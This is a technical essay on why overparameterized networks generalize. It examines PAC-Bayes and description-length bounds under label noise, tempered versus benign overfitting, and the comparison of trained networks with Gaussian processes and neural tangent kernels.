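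In one experiment, a four-layer convolutional network and a two-layer fully connected network reached zero training error on 10,000 pictures from two-class versions of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with growing shares of corrupted labels. The bound and the test error both rose with the share of corrupted labels, and both put the three datasets in the same order. Across 19 architectures and five datasets, the bound also followed how quickly test error fell with more data.

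This agreement arises because −ln p(y) is a sum of terms that each measure how surprising the next label is. If the error probability ε is small and similar for all inputs, each term is about ε. Suppose the error after k examples is bk^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Averaging n such terms gives about bn^(−α)/(1 − α), which is the current error multiplied by 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, the bound approaches twice the true error.

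The argument assumes that the error goes to zero, so it does not apply to labels with permanent noise. The numerical values also rely on two approximations without guarantees, one in estimating the marginal likelihood and the other in treating a trained network as a random draw from the posterior. A Gaussian process classifier that predicts by sampling from its posterior does not need the second approximation. For such a model, the experiments are good evidence that an existing type of theorem distinguishes between data the model can learn and data it can only memorize.

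### What the bound costs when labels are wrong

To see how the bounds treat noisy labels, suppose a training set has 50,000 examples in ten classes, and someone changes 20% of the labels at random to one of the other nine classes. If the test labels have the same noise, the noise floor is 0.20.

Recording whether each label is wrong takes 0.722 bits on average. For the 20% that are wrong, recording which of the nine other classes replaced the true one takes another log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, or 0.634 bits averaged over all the labels. The total is 1.356 bits per example, or about 67,800 bits. Nikolaou proves that every interpolating predictor stores exactly this much information about the noise, so a better file format cannot use fewer bits than this on average.

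The table compares the resulting bounds with the errors of actual predictors. The bounds leave out the description length of the rule for the true classes, and including it would only raise them.

| Predictor or bound | Error on equally noisy labels |
|---|---|
| Always predicts the true class (noise floor) | 0.20 |
| Copies one noisy label from an example of the same class | 0.36 |
| Bound for interpolating functions | 0.61 |
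| Simple countable hypothesis bound | 0.69 |
| Random guessing | 0.90 |

For random labels, the number of bits needed per example rises to log₂ 10 = 3.32, and the bound for interpolating functions becomes 0.90, the error rate of guessing. Zhang and colleagues proposed that any good measure of generalization should differ between real and random labels. Wilson says that these bounds do, and the calculation supports this.

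However, the bound doesn't show that the overfitting is benign. A predictor with no excess risk and one that copies noisy labels both satisfy a limit of 0.61. More data does not tighten the bound, because the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of examples. An interpolating predictor's generalization gap is at least the noise floor, so the penalty must always be at least that large, but here it is about three times that minimum.

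The same problem affects bounds based on the mutual information between the training data and the trained model. Nikolaou shows that for every interpolating predictor, such a bound stays above a minimum determined by the label noise. For errors between 0 and 1 in this example, that minimum is again 0.69.

### The shortest program that fits the noise

Perhaps a preference for simple functions makes overfitting benign even though the bound is too loose to prove it. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, tested this idea with a learning rule that returns the shortest computer program that fits every training label. For two classes, if each label is wrong with probability q, the rule's expected error tends to 2q(1 − q), which is 0.18 when q = 0.1. The overfitting is therefore tempered rather than benign, and no better than that of the nearest-neighbour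 rule.

Suppose the first part of a program is short and computes the true classes, and the second part reverses the answer for the mislabelled training examples. If the second part is a list of those examples, a new input will almost never be on it, so the program will predict nearly as well as the true rule. But the list needs enough bits to identify each mislabelled input, and a shorter program exists.

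The program can use a huge numbered collection of random functions, each of which reverses the answer for 10% of all possible inputs. It stores the number of a function that reverses exactly the training labels that the noise reversed. A random function does this with a probability of about 2^(−0.469n), so its number takes about 0.469 bits per example, the least that can encode the noise. But the chosen function also reverses 10% of the answers for new inputs, which causes the extra error.

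Manoj and Srebro's proof contains an inequality that also shows what a less harmful program would cost. If the program reverses the true class for a share r of new inputs, it needs at least

q log₂(q/r) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − r))

more bits per example than the noise itself. With q = 0.1 and r = 0.001, this is 0.53. The table puts both programs into the bound for interpolating functions, again leaving out the cost of the true rule.

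| How the program fits the wrong labels | Bits per example | True error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 10% of new inputs | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Reverses 0.1% of new inputs | at least 1.00 | 0.10 | at least 0.50 |

The program that predicts better is more than twice as long, and its bound is no better than chance. On noisy data, a preference for short programs therefore selects the one that predicts worse. A short description explains why the program still learns the true rule, but it doesn't explain how fitting the noise could become harmless.

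A Gaussian process can do better in the earlier example of the cat photographs. If the model is the sign of a process with a constant kernel and a nugget, and 10% of a very large number of labels are wrong, the negative log marginal likelihood is about 0.47 bits per label, so the PAC-Bayes bound is also 0.28. A single function drawn from the posterior has its own random value at every new photograph and disagrees with the majority label 10% of the time. Its error on noisy labels is 0.18, like that of the shortest program. But the posterior mean averages over those random values, so the error of its sign tends to the noise floor of 0.10.

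The PAC-Bayes bound limits the error of a random draw and doesn't account for the benefit of averaging. A majority vote is wrong only where at least half of the draws are wrong, so its error is at most twice the draws' average error. The bound therefore limits the vote's error to about 0.56, which is too loose to be useful for a predictor with almost no excess risk.

### When simplicity gives no guarantee

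Programs are a favourable case, because any ordinary programming language can describe random-looking functions at low cost. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, consider arbitrary priors over a countable set of functions. They study rules that minimize

λ × (bits to describe the function) + (bits to identify its training errors).

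As λ approaches zero, the rule returns the function with the highest prior probability among those that fit every label. They prove that, with noisy labels, this function's expected error can come arbitrarily close to 1, which is worse than guessing, even if the prior gives a good predictor a probability of at least 0.1. This is consistent with the countable hypothesis bound, because under such a prior the functions that fit the noise have such low probabilities that their bounds are vacuous.

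With λ = 1 and 10% label noise, the limiting error can be as high as 0.28. To reach the noise floor under every such prior, λ has to grow with the number of examples, for instance in proportion to its square root. The rule then accepts training errors in exchange for a simpler function, as textbooks recommend. Wilson distinguishes his proposal from that approach because his lets a model fit all the data, but under label noise only the textbook approach is guaranteed to reach the noise floor for every such prior.

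Some priors can do better than the worst case. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves that the smallest neural network that fits noisy labels, and a randomly drawn network that fits them, both overfit in a tempered way. The proof assumes that the number of training examples is large compared with the square of the input dimension. Like the result for short programs, this result supports the claim that interpolating models can predict much better than chance, but not that their excess risk vanishes.

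Some bounds can establish benign overfitting in linear models. Koehler and colleagues (2021) applied uniform convergence only to functions that interpolate the training data, whereas ordinary uniform convergence also covers functions that do not. They bounded the smallest norm an interpolating function can have, then bounded the expected error of all interpolating functions with norms up to that bound. In linear regression with Gaussian data, the resulting error bound can fall to the noise floor under conditions like those for benign overfitting. It can do so because it uses detailed information about the distribution of the inputs, which a count of bits leaves out.

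### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the word "simplicity" in these explanations. Classical theory ties generalization to the simplicity of a class of functions. A class of ten functions has low capacity even if describing each function takes a million digits, so it has the same kind of guarantee as a class of ten straight lines. The newer explanations rely instead on properties of the single function that training returns, such as a low norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects these properties to generalization as robustly as classical theory connects capacity to it.

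They add that the simplicity of a single function depends on the encoding. Someone could design a file format in which a one-bit file stands for a very irregular function, and all other functions need an extra bit. Nothing in the learning problem makes this format wrong. If we fix it before seeing the data, the countable hypothesis bound holds for it as it does for any ordinary format.

That bound limits the error of a single function by its description length, so it is a candidate for the missing theorem. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that it is tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. The proof supports their reply, because it uses no fact about simplicity and would still work if we shuffled the prior probabilities among the functions. It works because few functions can have a high prior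 probability. For example, at most 1,024 functions can have a probability of 1/1,024 or more. The guarantee therefore still comes from the small size of a class, although the class grows gradually as we allow longer descriptions.

Wilson answers several parts of this objection, starting with encoding. A program in one language can run in another through a compiler, so changing the language adds at most the length of the compiler. Wilson puts this at no more than kilobytes, which is negligible beside datasets that can take up terabytes. But the bound compares the number of bits with the number of examples, not with the storage size of the data. Ten kilobytes make no practical difference for a model trained on a trillion tokens, but they can raise a bound from near zero to 0.67 for the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, the dataset at the centre of this dispute, so the choice of language matters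 there.

Wilson's second answer is that the prior doesn't have to match how the data arose, or even be the prior that the model used. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but never false. This answers the objection that a useful bound must rest on an unproved assumption. Once the prior is fixed and a bound of 16.6% has been calculated, the guarantee needs only independent examples from one distribution. The assumption about the data matters for explaining why the bound is 16.6% and not 100%.

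Wilson's answer is that real data have low complexity. Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks, especially large transformers (the type of network behind most language models), favour functions with short descriptions, and that real-world datasets tend to have short descriptions too. They found that even convolutional networks, designed for images, have a bias that suits tables of data. This would explain why one type of model works on many different problems.

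If Goldblum and colleagues are right, they supply what Sterkenburg and colleagues say is missing. But their answer is an empirical claim about data that may hold in some domains and not others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues (2025), who found that a bias towards simplicity is not always useful, and that standard networks have a nearly ideal bias for image classification but not for tabular data. They also cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who trace success on images to specific statistical patterns, such as regularities that repeat across scales. Such an explanation might not need a general notion of simplicity.

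Sterkenburg and colleagues are therefore right that the bound alone does not justify preferring simple functions. This is compatible with Wilson's point, also correct, that an existing theorem can guarantee low error for models that can fit noise, without restricting the class of functions.

### A certificate and an explanation

A test set can certify that a model generalizes without explaining why it does. If we measure a finished classifier's error on 10,000 fresh test pictures, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that its expected error is at most 1.2 percentage points higher than the measured error. This guarantee is the countable hypothesis bound with all the prior probability on a single function, and it is much tighter than most bounds calculated from training data.

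A compression bound explains more, because it shows that compressing well is sufficient for a trained model to have low error. Experiments on larger networks and corrupted labels have confirmed this prediction. The bound does not explain why training finds a compressible function or why such a function fits the data.

For a Gaussian process, the choice of kernel settles the first of these questions, but the second also depends on the data. An RBF kernel on raw pixels predicts well only to the extent that pictures with similar pixels belong to the same class. This is only partly true in CIFAR-10, as Zhang's 46% test error for this type of kernel shows.

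PAC-Bayes bounds therefore support Wilson's claim for the weaker senses of benign overfitting. They explain how a Gaussian process that can fit random labels can still be guaranteed low error on structured ones, and for moderate label noise they can guarantee lower error than guessing. To explain why a wrong label does little harm at nearby inputs, we still need the analysis of nuggets, eigenvalues and averaging. That analysis also uses existing mathematics, but it depends on the kernel and the input distribution.

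## Whether the result carries over to trained networks

The Gaussian process example helps explain neural networks only if both generalize for the same reason. The best candidate is that both favour the same functions among those that fit the data. Mathematicians can prove versions of this for infinitely wide networks, and several experiments test it on networks of ordinary width.

### Two kernels for infinitely wide networks

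Neal's limit concerns networks with one hidden layer and random weights, but repeating the argument layer by layer extends it to deep networks. Pleiss and Cunningham explain why in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*. If the random weights in every layer except the last are held fixed, the output is a sum of hidden-unit values with normally distributed weights, so it is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the fixed weights. With H hidden units in the last hidden layer, this kernel is an average of H terms, and its variation between random draws shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√H. They prove that the whole network is a Gaussian process exactly when this variation disappears.

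For the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, the limiting kernel has a simple formula. If two inputs of equal length have correlation ρ at one layer of a network without biases, their correlation at the next layer is

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]/π.

The similarity between two unrelated inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two. The formula does not contain the labels, so the architecture alone determines the kernel.

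That limit describes untrained networks and Bayesian inference with them. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues found a matching result for training. If gradient descent on the squared error takes very small steps, the output at x changes at the rate

−Σ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of two gradients, those of the outputs at x and x′ with respect to the weights. Θ is called the neural tangent kernel. In an ordinary network it changes during training. In a very wide network with the standard scaling for this limit, changing the output by 1 requires each weight to move by only about 1/√H. With 10,000 hidden units that is 0.01, while the weights themselves have a typical size of 1. In the limit, Θ keeps its initial value, and training until the network fits every label gives

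f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the output before training. Averaging over random starting points removes f₀, which has mean zero. What remains is ridgeless kernel regression, or the mean of a zero-noise Gaussian process with kernel Θ.

If Θ is 1 for each of the two nearly identical photographs with itself and 0.9 between them, errors shared by both photographs shrink like e^(−1.9t), while opposite errors shrink like e^(−0.1t). At t = 2, training has removed 98% of the error if both labels are +1, but only 18% if one is +1 and the other −1. Gradient descent therefore fits labels that agree across inputs similar under the kernel much sooner than it fits conflicting labels, such as those produced by noise. This is a natural explanation of why early stopping helped the networks of Mallinar and colleagues.

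The kernel for training differs from the kernel for Bayesian inference, so the theorems do not prove that ordinary training selects the functions a Bayesian would favour, even at infinite width.

### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared trained networks directly with Gaussian processes. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST digits to distinguish even from odd numbers, stopping as soon as it fitted every training label. They then recorded its predictions on 100 test digits and treated each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns of predictions as a different function. They repeated this from a million random starting points and drew a million functions from the posterior of the infinitely wide network's Gaussian process.

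The same few tens of those 10³⁰ patterns accounted for 90% of the results of both methods. Their frequencies under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The table compares this experiment with a later one, in which Mingard and colleagues randomized a fifth of the training labels and used 50 test digits.

| | Original labels | 20% of labels randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Average test error, trained networks | 1.88% | 13.4% |
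| Average test error, Gaussian process | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Share of trained networks whose function the Gaussian process also produced | 97.70% | 24.3% |
| Share of Gaussian process draws whose function training also produced | 99.96% | 99.3% |

With the original labels, training found almost the same few functions as the Gaussian process, out of an enormous number that fit the data. This is strong evidence that the two agree for a shared reason. Convolutional networks on clothing pictures, a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on radar data also showed clear correlations, although some of these comparisons relied on an approximate posterior. Adding a pooling layer, which summarizes neighbouring values, to a convolutional network made its most accurate function more probable under both training and the Gaussian process.

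Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by how much of weight space each function occupies. If the weight settings that produce one function take up billions of times more space than those that produce another, gradient descent is far more likely to reach the first. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already reported similar agreement for small networks learning functions of binary inputs, along with possible signs that training sometimes departs from random sampling.

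The results with randomized labels weaken the case considerably. Training still found nearly all the functions the Gaussian process favoured, but most of the trained networks reached functions the Gaussian process never produced, and their average error was more than twice as high. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to a weaker preference for particular functions when some labels are wrong. No small set of functions then dominates the posterior, so the details of the optimization matter more. This explanation is reasonable, but the agreement is still weakest for noisy labels, which are central to the dispute over benign overfitting.

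Training settings also affected the error when the labels were correct. With the Adam optimizer, the average error was 1.13% when each step used 32 examples and 2.67% when it used 512. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects because they are tiny compared with the gap between these networks' errors and the 50% error of a typical function that fits the training set. The differences still matter to practitioners, because changing one setting more than doubled the error.

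Another result complicates the explanation based on wide-network theory. The neural tangent kernel, which is supposed to describe training, reproduced only 65.8% of the functions that gradient descent found, weighted by how often it found them. It therefore matched training less well than the Bayesian kernel did, although its average error was similar at 1.69%.

### Changing the prior

Trained networks could agree with Gaussian processes even if the prior were not responsible, so a better test is to change the prior and see whether trained networks change with it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) does this with a ten-layer network that learns functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. The paper measures each function's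 complexity by how well a standard compression method shortens its list of 128 outputs.

The strength of a simplicity preference matters because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2ᴷ, so if the prior probability of each one falls like 2^(−aK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). If a = 1, every level of complexity receives the same total. If a = 0.9, functions of complexity 120 together receive 1,024 times as much probability as those of complexity 20, although each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one.

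Experimenters can weaken a tanh network's preference for simple functions by drawing its initial weights from a wider distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, the total prior probability was nearly the same at each level of complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function, but most of the total probability was on complex functions because there were so many of them.

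The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it fit all of them, then tested it on the other 64. On simple target functions, the network with the weaker preference generalized much worse. On very complex targets, both did badly. Choosing uniformly among all functions that fit the 64 training labels did no better than chance on any target. The researchers also used the prior to predict the complexity of the functions that training found. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity by the chance that its best functions fit the training set, and the resulting distribution was close to the one measured from 1,000 training runs.

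Another part of the experiment supports Wilson's distinction between soft preferences and restrictions. The researchers discarded all functions above a chosen complexity, then raised the limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further hardly changed the error of the network with a strong preference for simple functions, while the uniform learner's error grew steadily. A large class of functions therefore does little harm to a learner that rarely chooses the complex ones.

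On MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider distributions of initial weights and deeper tanh networks also reduced accuracy and made complex functions more likely before training. This evidence is less direct, because nobody can calculate the full prior for such problems, and changing the initial weights also changes how gradient descent proceeds. In the small experiment, the successful prediction makes it much more plausible that the prior caused the difference, rather than a side effect on optimization.

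### Guess and check

If most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalize, gradient descent should not be necessary for generalization. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) with a procedure called guess and check. It draws all the weights at random, keeps them if the network classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise draws again.

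They applied it to two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 parameters. The training sets had between 2 and 32 examples. They could not be much larger, because with a 50% chance of guessing each label correctly, fitting 32 labels would take about four billion attempts. The networks found this way generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Wilson also cites Geiping and colleagues (2021), who found that on large residual networks, gradient descent on the full training set did nearly as well as the usual method, which uses small random batches.

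These results make it unlikely that the special properties of stochastic gradient descent are necessary for networks to generalize at all. They are much weaker evidence about networks trained on 50,000 pictures, because LeNet was trained on at most 32. In matrix factorization, a common simplified model of network training, guess and check provably gets worse as width grows and can do worse than gradient descent, while greater depth improves it. The question is still open for wide, deep networks.

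*Deep lifts* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why random draws can work without any optimizer. Its result applies to a network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all the settings that fit the training labels. If a smaller network of width w and depth d closely approximates the true function, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is because the small network fits inside the large one in many ways, for instance with many weights that have no effect on the output. Weight settings that reproduce the small network's behaviour therefore take up much more space than settings that fit the data but generalize badly.

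For a small network of width w = 10 and depth d = 3 inside a large one of width W = 1,000 and depth D = 10, wdWD is 300,000. The large network has about 10 million weights, so the bound depends much more on the size of the solution than a parameter count would suggest. But it is useful only with well over 300,000 examples. The guarantee is weaker when a share ε of the labels is wrong, because the bound then contains a term of about Wε. At a width of 1,000, this term reaches 1 if one label in a thousand is wrong. The theorem therefore supports the idea that architecture alone can favour good solutions, but gives little information about how much wrong labels harm a wide network.

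### What networks learn that a fixed kernel cannot

According to Wilson, neural networks differ from other models mainly in that they learn representations. A model with fixed basis functions has the form f(x) = wᵀφ(x), and training changes only the weights w. A network has the form f(x) = wᵀφ(x, v), where v contains the weights of its earlier layers. Training changes v as well as w, so it also changes the basis functions and which inputs the network treats as similar.

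Wilson's example is predicting the angle of a face in a photograph. Two different people at the same angle can have very different pixel values, so a kernel based on the distance between pixels treats their photographs as dissimilar. A network can learn internal features that are close together for photographs with similar angles. A fixed kernel can predict 60 degrees well when trained on many photographs at 59 and 61 degrees, but a network with suitable features can do so when trained only on much larger and smaller angles.

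The benefit can be large even for a simple function. Suppose the inputs have 1,000 independent coordinates, and the label is the square of the first one. The high-dimensional kernels discussed earlier treat all coordinates alike, so they need more than about a million examples to learn quadratic functions. A learner that identifies the first coordinate as the only relevant one just has to fit a curve in one variable. A network in the neural tangent kernel limit can't identify that coordinate, because its hidden weights move too little.

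Pleiss and Cunningham studied this loss of features in deep Gaussian processes, which feed the output of one Gaussian process into another. Widening an ordinary neural network increases the range of functions it can represent, which can hide the harm from losing features. A deep Gaussian process with suitable kernels can already approximate any continuous function at any width, so they could study the loss separately. They proved that as its layers become wider, a deep Gaussian process approaches an ordinary Gaussian process with a single fixed kernel.

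At finite width, the posterior mean is an average over many kernels, with more weight on those that suit the labels. In the infinite-width limit, all the weight is on one kernel, which doesn't depend on the labels. On a noisy step function, a two-layer process of width 1 learned to treat inputs on opposite sides of the step as unrelated and fitted the jump well. The infinitely wide version had to use the same length scale everywhere, so it blurred the jump.

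The experiments on real data are consistent with this. On six regression datasets with at most 1,000 training points, deep Gaussian processes usually predicted best at width 1 or 2, and Bayesian networks with one hidden layer usually predicted best with 8 to 16 units. Conventionally trained networks with a penalty on large weights were most accurate at a width of around 1,000 on MNIST and between 500 and 1,000 on CIFAR-10.

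With almost no weight penalty, however, wider networks did as well as narrower ones on MNIST, or better. Pleiss and Cunningham say their theory may not apply there, because such weak penalties correspond to implausibly broad priors. This weakens the result as an objection to Wilson, since Zhang's best-known runs used no penalty. Infinitely wide networks can also keep learning features if their weights and learning rates are scaled differently, so the loss of feature learning comes from the particular limit that turns networks into kernel methods, not from width itself.

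### The accuracy gap

Wilson and Izmailov's Gaussian process, which used a fixed kernel, reached 54.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but much of its disadvantage relative to trained networks came from comparing raw pixels. When Zhang and colleagues applied a Gaussian kernel to the output of random convolutional filters, the error came within about three points of their unregularized Inception network's. The filters were untrained, so most of the advantage over raw pixels came from the convolutional architecture, not from learned features.

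Better kernels have since closed part of the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues (2019) calculated the exact neural tangent kernel of a convolutional network and reached 77% accuracy. This was about six points below the same architecture trained at finite width without batch normalization (a method of rescaling the hidden units' values during training). In 2023 Adlam and colleagues reached 91.2%, then the highest accuracy for a pure kernel method, by using an infinite-width kernel and adding altered copies of the pictures to make the training set twenty times larger.

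Wide residual networks had already reached about 96% in 2016, also with altered copies. Their error was about 4%, against 8.8% for the best kernel, so the kernel made more than twice as many mistakes. Networks that first learn features from other pictures do better still. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reached 99.5% in 2020 with a vision transformer trained beforehand on about 300 million images. A kernel chosen in advance cannot benefit from such training.

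Mingard and colleagues distinguish why large models generalize at all from how to make them generalize better. On this view, the similarity between networks and Gaussian processes explains the first, and feature learning matters mostly for the second. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this division fairly well, since kernels with no learned features do far better than the 10% expected from guessing. But the division is less useful for harder tasks, where the extra accuracy may be the main reason to use a network. Mingard and colleagues expect feature learning to be important in explaining why networks outperform other methods on large datasets.

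### Sharpened posteriors

A different objection concerns finite Bayesian networks, which can learn features. If networks generalize because training approximates Bayesian inference, exact Bayesian inference should predict at least as well as training. But when Wenzel and colleagues (2020) sampled weights from approximate posteriors, the Bayesian predictions were worse than those of a single network trained by gradient descent. The predictions improved greatly when the researchers artificially sharpened the posterior.

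Sharpening raises the posterior probabilities to the power 1/T, with T below 1, and rescales them to sum to one. Researchers call the result a cold posterior because T acts as a temperature. If one function has a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, setting T = 0.1 changes these to about 0.98 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the most probable weights, as in ordinary training with a weight penalty. The finding therefore suggested that networks did well partly because training departs from Bayesian inference.

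Wilson and Izmailov's point that every model is misspecified supports sharpening as a practical method, but doesn't explain why the best temperature is so far below 1. Aitchison (2021) offered a more specific explanation based on how people build datasets. Suppose a picture enters the dataset only if three labellers independently agree on its class. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the probability that all three choose it is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The correct likelihood is then the usual one raised to the third power, which has much the same effect as T = 1/3. On this account, the sharpened posterior is closer to proper Bayesian inference because the dataset contains unusually clear examples.

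Izmailov, Wilson and colleagues (2021) questioned the cold posterior effect itself. They approximated the posterior accurately with a sampling method that needs far more computation, and found that networks predicted well without sharpening it. They attributed most of the effect to data augmentation, the use of altered copies of the training pictures. Pleiss and Cunningham also left augmentation out of their comparisons because it has no probabilistic interpretation.

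These replies greatly weaken the objection. They also show that Bayesian predictions depend on details that the simple comparison with a Gaussian process leaves out, such as how people selected the labels and whether a shifted copy of a picture counts as new evidence.

### A new theory or a better prior

Learning a representation does not by itself require a new kind of generalization bound. Suppose a Bayesian starts with a list of N kernels and gives each the same prior probability. The marginal likelihood of the mixture is at least 1/N times that of the best kernel, so choosing a kernel from the data adds at most ln N to the negative log marginal likelihood. With 50,000 examples and a thousand kernels, this is 0.00014 per example.

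Choosing from even an enormous list of kernels can improve the bound. Suppose a standard kernel gives each label an average probability of 0.6, for a PAC-Bayes bound of about 0.40. If the best of 2^10,000 kernels gives each label a probability of 0.9, the bound for the mixture is about 0.22, including the penalty for choosing. The theorem used for a fixed kernel still applies, even though the learner has adapted its kernel to the labels.

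Pleiss and Cunningham show that a finite-width deep model is this kind of mixture, with a continuous range of kernels instead of a list. Wilson also points out that networks are not the only models that can learn representations. For example, deep kernel learning uses a network to transform the inputs of a Gaussian process and learns both together. The guarantee does not depend on the method used to find the final function, so it also covers networks trained by gradient descent. To this extent, representation learning calls for a better account of the prior, and a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel is too narrow to model it.

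A bound calculated after training can't predict which features a network will learn or how many examples it will need. Mingard and colleagues say the understanding of feature learning is still at an early stage, even for infinitely wide networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues want their proposed learning mechanics to provide this missing account of training. That would be a new theory of how networks reach functions that generalize. The existing bounds would still explain why low training error and a short description guarantee low expected error.

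A better prior may not be enough to describe the result of training either. In the experiment with randomized labels, three quarters of the trained networks found functions that the Gaussian process never produced. Some of that difference may come from features that the fixed kernel can't learn, and some from the path of gradient descent. Comparing the trained networks with an accurate posterior for networks of the same finite width would help separate these causes, because both would allow feature learning but only the trained networks would depend on gradient descent.
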